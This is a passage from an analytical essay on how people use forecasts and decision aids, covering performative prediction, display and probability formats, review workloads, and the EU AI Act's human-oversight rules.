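In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions affect them, but also shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. With the enemy that preparations deter, a forecast of 80% would reduce attacks to 32 per 100 nights, but it would look badly wrong, with an average Brier score of 0.45, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Software trained only for accuracy would forecast 50%, which would allow 18 more attacks per 100 nights.

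When preparations provoke the enemy, the Brier score is an even worse guide. A forecast of 0% leads to 20 attacks per 100 nights and a forecast of 100% leads to 80, yet both score 0.20. Both forecasts score well by moving events towards something easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. The usual way to score well is learning, which means predicting events better as they are.

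Developers commonly retrain their software on recent data when conditions change. With the first enemy, a forecast of 80% leads to attacks on 32% of nights. The software then forecasts 32%, the commander relaxes, and attacks rise to 61%. The next rates are 44% and 54%, and the forecasts eventually settle at 50%. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining settles in this way if the data do not respond too strongly to the forecast, which in this example means that a change in the forecast must change the attack rate by a smaller amount. The developers would then see forecasts that matched the data and might find no reason to change them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this result to an echo chamber.

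Forecasts may never stabilise under retraining when people respond to a threshold. Suppose a commander blocks a bridge whenever the forecast chance of a crossing is at least 50%. The enemy crosses on 80% of nights when the bridge is open and on 10% when it is blocked. No fixed forecast matches the crossing rate it produces, and retraining makes the software switch endlessly between forecasts of 80% and 10%. The software could still appear accurate by forecasting 49% on four nights in seven and 51% on the other three. The enemy would then cross on half of all nights, so the forecasts would look perfectly accurate if rounded to 50%. Always forecasting 51% would look very inaccurate, but it would cut crossings to 10% of nights because the commander would always block the bridge.

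### Judging a forecast that people act on

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about. That aim suits a website that wants to predict reliably what its visitors will watch, but it suits a commander less well, because "working well" usually means predicting accurately, and a commander would rather prevent an attack. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes a similar distinction and gives the example of predicting a medical condition early to prevent it.

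One way to judge such forecasts is to treat each one as a possible cause of what happens next. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) does this by modelling the outcome as depending on both the facts of the case and the prediction. Their effects are hard to separate if the software always makes the same prediction from the same facts. Randomly changing the forecast would help, but small changes require a lot of data. With the enemy that preparations deter, showing the commander a forecast of 75% on some nights and 85% on others would change the attack rate by only six percentage points. Detecting this reliably would take about 950 nights of each, which a commander will never have, though a large website could collect that much data in minutes.

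It is more efficient to withhold some forecasts entirely. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which cannot affect events because nobody acts on them. An experimenter could show the commander a randomly chosen half of the forecasts and seal the rest. When the forecast was 80%, the enemy would attack on 80% of the sealed nights, as predicted, but on only 32% of the others. The sealed half would measure the forecast's accuracy, and the difference between the halves would measure how many attacks it prevented. About 20 nights of each would be enough to detect a difference this large.

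The RAID experimenters already paused every game to hand over new forecasts, so they could have withheld some at random. In a real war, no commander could justify hiding a warning from troops who might die without it, but in a wargame the only harm is a lower score.

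## What the experiments say about design

Withholding forecasts at random would show whether an aid helps, but its designers also have to decide what to put on the screen, when to show it and how much checking to leave to people. Experiments that compare versions of an aid give partial answers to these questions.

### Saying what is happening or what to do

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, but the two kinds of stall require nearly opposite responses. After a wing stall the pilot lowers the nose, and after a tail stall the pilot pulls back. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two aids on 27 commercial pilots in a simulator. Nine pilots had a status display, which showed where the ice was. Nine had a command display, which showed how to respond, and nine had neither. Each pilot flew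 20 approaches, 16 of them with ice, and the aids were right 70% of the time.

Both displays helped pilots when they were accurate, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those without an aid. The harm was greatest with the command display, which told pilots how to respond, and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. A pilot who is told only where the ice is must still choose a response, and may notice while choosing that the diagnosis doesn't fit how the aircraft is behaving.

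Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), whose project included the experiment, give stall rates of 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. They don't explain whether these figures combine the two displays, and 89% is 8 in 9, so it may rest on very few flights. If the figures are roughly right, an aid that is correct a share r of the time reduces stalls only when

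18r + 89(1 − r) < 30,

which requires r to be above 83%. At 70%, the aided pilots would stall about 39% of the time, more often than pilots with no aid at all.

Sarter and Schroeder recommend status displays unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for emergencies such as a stall, where acting at once may matter more than avoiding an occasional wrong action.

Later trials are consistent with this advice but don't test it. The Colorado social workers saw a score with no recommendation and seem to have benefited. The Dane County judge saw both a score and a recommendation, and the judge's errors did not change significantly. The two trials differed in too many other ways to show whether the recommendation mattered. An aid may also influence the choice without making a recommendation. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Time Stress*, a study of tactical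 decision aids, individuals made better decisions because the aid improved their grasp of the situation. Groups with an aid tended to recommend risky plans that were unlikely to succeed, and the accuracy of their assessments did not explain why. An aid that works for a lone commander therefore needs to be tested with a staff as well.

### Probabilities and warnings

A probability lets users with different costs act at different thresholds, as in the cost-loss model, while a warning sets one threshold for everyone. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, argue for giving people probabilities. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes an experiment that directly compares probabilities with warnings.

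In one experiment, psychology students managed a simulated road maintenance company through 120 winter days. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $6,000, so salting was cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Everyone saw a temperature forecast. Some students also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage ("20% chance") or a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). Others got advice from software that applied the 17% rule. Students who managed the budget well earned a few real dollars.

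The results below are for the 150 students who began with fairly accurate forecasts and later received poor ones. LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost, so luck with the weather did not affect the scores. The last two columns cover only nights when the chance of frost was between 10% and 23%, close to the threshold.

| Shown with the temperature | Average loss per day from poor decisions | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Failed to salt when it paid | Salted when it did not pay |
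|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 | 51% | 30% |
| Advice | $293 | 2.21 | 51% | 22% |
| Percentage | $223 | 2.58 | 65% | 10% |
| Frequency | $205 | 2.82 | 54% | 21% |

Students who saw either kind of probability did significantly better than those who saw only the temperature. The advice made no significant difference, although anyone who had followed it every night would have lost nothing. One likely reason is that when the software advises salting at a 20% risk, the night turns out mild four times in five, and a student who can't see the 20% may conclude that the software is unreliable. Real warnings have a similar problem. LeClerc notes that 40% of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders before Hurricane Ike in 2008, despite warnings of "certain death".

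Close to the threshold, however, students who saw the percentages failed to salt in 65% of the cases where salting was worth the cost, compared with 51% for students who saw only the temperature. Students who said they had used a percentage as their threshold put it at 31% on average, and only two of the 155 students shown either kind of probability mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. A probability helps people distinguish a risky night from a safe one, but they also need to know how high it should be before they act. This matters most for rare disasters, where the right threshold may be 2% or 3% and a low number could reassure people who ought to leave. A display could give both figures, for example "20% chance of frost; salting pays above 17%". Someone would have to put a value on the loss to set that threshold, which is easier for a road company than for a commander.

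The advantage of showing probabilities also disappeared among the 134 students who received the poor forecasts first, for whom all four formats did about equally well.

Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, concludes that numerical probabilities help a broad range of people, not only the highly educated, provided that the format suits the decision. Most of this research is about weather, though, and weather forecasters can check a 20% forecast against long records. Software that predicts an enemy's actions may have no such record, and wrong reliability labels slowed people down in the Army Research Laboratory's microworld. The icing project's design included a continuously updated estimate of the aid's own reliability, which would warn a pilot when to distrust the aid, provided the estimate was accurate.

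### Deciding before seeing the answer

Someone who has seen an automated forecast can't easily give an independent opinion. One remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the forecast. This preserves whatever they know that isn't reflected in the forecast, and it produces the data an organisation needs to find out whether the person or the forecast is right when the two differ.

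There is little evidence that having people judge before they see the machine's answer improves decisions. The confirmation tree that Berger, Analytis and colleagues studied keeps the first person's judgement and the machine's separate, but it was less accurate than the machine alone. In Ming's forecasting pilot, the people who used AI to check their own guess had the worst scores, though they had chosen to work that way. Guessing first could do harm, since a person who has committed to an answer may look to the machine only for support. Neither study randomly assigned people to judge before or after seeing the machine's answer.

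The extra time is easier to estimate. Suppose an official takes three minutes to decide a case with the machine's answer on the screen, and two more to record a judgement beforehand (the figures are invented). The official then decides 12 cases an hour instead of 20. If the official recorded a first judgement in only a random tenth of cases, the rate would be almost 19 an hour, and the records would still show, over a few months, whether the official's own judgement was getting better or worse. An air traffic controller with less than a minute to act could do this only in a simulator.

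Acceptance could be the bigger obstacle. People may resent writing down an answer that an automated forecast is about to contradict, especially if a supervisor can read the record. An organisation that wants honest first judgements would probably have to promise not to use them in appraisals.

### Reasons that people can check

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which explanations mostly made people trust the software more, although designers often hope that explanations will help users notice when it is wrong. In Patton and colleagues' ship-steering experiment, a line of explanation slightly raised trust and left accuracy unchanged.

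Other results are more favourable. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined experiments and found that explanations were associated with better performance in those where participants also learned the right answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues found that highlighting a model's new information improved people's house-price guesses with one of the two models they tested.

An explanation seems most likely to expose an error when users can check it against something they know independently. One of the faulty plans in the Air Force's DASH experiments used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. If the plan had carried the note "assumes clear sky", an officer could have checked it against the weather report in seconds. A note that the plan resembled 83% of successful past plans would not have helped the officer find the error. The TADMUS display included a list of assumptions, which is the more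 helpful kind of explanation, but the Navy tested the list only together with the other panels, so its separate effect is unknown.

The choice of planning method also affects how much users need explained. Kott and colleagues rejected one technique for CADET partly because they doubted that officers would be comfortable with countermoves if they couldn't follow how the system produced them. CADET instead applies rules that officers recognise from doctrine, although this meant giving up any guarantee that its plans were the best available.

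### How much to show, and in what form

Some of the officers who graded CADET's plans disliked the amount of detail, and its users had trouble reading its grids even though they knew the format from their own work. Kott and colleagues suggest that a grid is shorthand for the reasoning of the person who fills it in. An officer who has spent four hours filling one in remembers why each entry is there, while an officer who receives 500 finished entries has to work out the reasons. This explanation is persuasive, but CADET's grids were also much larger than usual, and no experiment separated the effect of size from the effect of reading someone else's work.

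Software can easily hide detail, but the hidden part may contain a mistake. A sensible compromise would be to first show the main tasks and any conflicts the program couldn't resolve, and let the officer expand the rest. CADET's prototype already let users click on an entry to see which units were involved and where.

Its developers also wanted officers to use it like a spreadsheet, changing one element and seeing the whole plan recalculated within seconds. COMPOEX let users try changes in a similar way on simulated countries, and they thought its models were better for exploring than for predicting. Trying changes seems a better use of an unreliable model than getting a single forecast from it, because planners can find out which assumptions the result depends on. But the COMPOEX experiments did not compare planners who could try changes with planners who received one prediction from the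 same model.

Testing many changes can also make a plan look better than it is. Suppose a planner tests 20 versions of a plan that are equally good, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best-looking version will appear about 19 points better than the average one by luck alone. Kott and colleagues report that the COMPOEX teams ran plans in both versions of the simulated country, which gave them a partial safeguard. A plan that led by luck in the first version should lose its lead in the second, unless both versions contain the same mistake.

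### How many plans a staff can check

Running on one laptop, CADET needed about 20 seconds to produce a plan, so it could produce 180 an hour. The retired officer who reviewed its plans spent about 20 minutes on each, so checking them all at that rate would take 60 officers. Even a 20-minute review allows only 2.4 seconds for each entry in a 500-entry plan.

Officers can check more plans by spending less time on each. Suppose that 30% of the plans have a serious fault, that an officer finds it 60% of the time in a five-minute review and 90% of the time in a 20-minute one, and that officers never reject a sound plan. These figures are invented, but the 30% matches one DASH tool before its developers' proposed correction. For a staff of four officers working for an hour:

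| Review of each plan | Plans checked | Faulty plans missed | Faulty share of the plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer, 5 minutes | 48 | 5.8 | 15% |
| One officer, 20 minutes | 12 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Two officers, 20 minutes each | 6 | 0.02 | 0.4% |

The commander will carry out only one plan, so 48 hurried reviews are worth less than six careful ones. The last row is correct only if the two officers overlook different things. If both lack the weather report, they will miss the infrared weapon, and the share of faulty plans will stay at 4%.

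Producing plans faster therefore has little value once the staff has enough to choose from. Faster checking is more useful, and software can do part of it. A program can check thousands of plans for problems with fuel or range and for double-booked units, then pass on a handful for people to judge. It can catch only the faults it has data about. The remaining errors would be rarer and subtler, and so probably harder for a tired officer to find.

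Civilian agencies face the same limit. Ben Green told the Financial Times that human oversight of algorithms doesn't always work, partly because of tight schedules and heavy caseloads (reproduced in the Ford School's *In the Media*, 2025).

### Training and preparation

Planners trained for a week before the COMPOEX planning exercise, and Kott and colleagues call such training "a strict necessity". They add that people from different agencies may need days or even weeks to learn one another's vocabulary and rehearse a shared way of working. The training seems to have had some effect, since the planners turned to the support staff less often as the exercise went on. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, however, just half an hour of training was associated with a sizeable improvement. The amount of training people need depends on the tool and on how many others they have to work with.

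People who know how to operate an aid may not know when to doubt it, and Green finds little reason to think that training corrects over-reliance. Practicing with an aid that sometimes fails, and seeing the right answer immediately afterward, might help more than a lecture on automation bias.

The order of that practice matters. In the road-salting experiment, students who began with poor forecasts trusted the later, accurate ones less than students who had received accurate ones from the start (2.36 against 2.86 out of 5). They also lost more money through poor decisions on those forecasts ($169 a day against $111), despite having had more practice. If an army issues unfinished software to improve it with users' comments, the users may have given up on it by the time it works. It would be safer to let people see failures in a simulator, where an instructor can explain them, and to keep the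 tool out of real operations until it is fairly reliable.

Someone also has to prepare the data, as the developers of the best DASH tool did. COMPOEX's modellers began six months before the main experiment, in a three-day workshop with specialists from three countries' armed forces, several US civilian agencies and a non-governmental organisation. A headquarters that buys such a tool but lacks the people to do this work shouldn't expect the results its developers achieved.

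### What the law requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act includes rules on several of these points. It doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover an aid like RAID, but its high-risk category includes many uses in education, asylum and criminal justice. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, the makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

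These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, but an amending law has postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as those above and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties were delayed partly because companies lacked technical standards to follow in order to comply. By October only one, on quality management, had been published.

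Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the duty to make awareness of the bias possible falls on the company that provides the system, but the bias arises in the organisation that uses it, which sets caseloads and deadlines. Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to appoint competent overseers, and IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that it must also give them proper support. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the awareness rule will be easy to enforce, because proving that an overseer relied too heavily on a machine requires knowing the right decision. In bail cases, the selective labels problem often makes the right decision impossible to know.

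Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions. The students who ignored good advice about salt relied on it too little, and a warning about over-reliance might have made them even less likely to follow it.

Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies therefore give false reassurance and let agencies and vendors escape blame for faulty software, Green argues. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, and then to submit its case to public review. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that current American proposals, from the White House's policy framework to state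 bills, also rely on the untested assumption that people can provide the oversight expected of them.

The experiments support much of this, but not all of it. Air traffic controllers missed a conflict that their software had also missed, and people often reject good advice along with bad. But the Colorado social workers apparently did better with the score than the score would have done alone, so human oversight can work when people have relevant information that the software lacks and some time to think.

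Article 14 has one rule more specific than awareness. For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although governments may waive this requirement for policing and border control. The rule resembles the last row of the table of reviews and has the same weakness if both people look at the same blurred photograph.

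An agency could measure how well its overseers catch errors by inserting 50 faulty recommendations into a year of cases and withdrawing each one before anyone acted on it. Catching 45 would justify some confidence in the arrangement, but if staff caught only 15, the agency would need better software, fewer cases per person or a different display, however well its staff understood automation bias.
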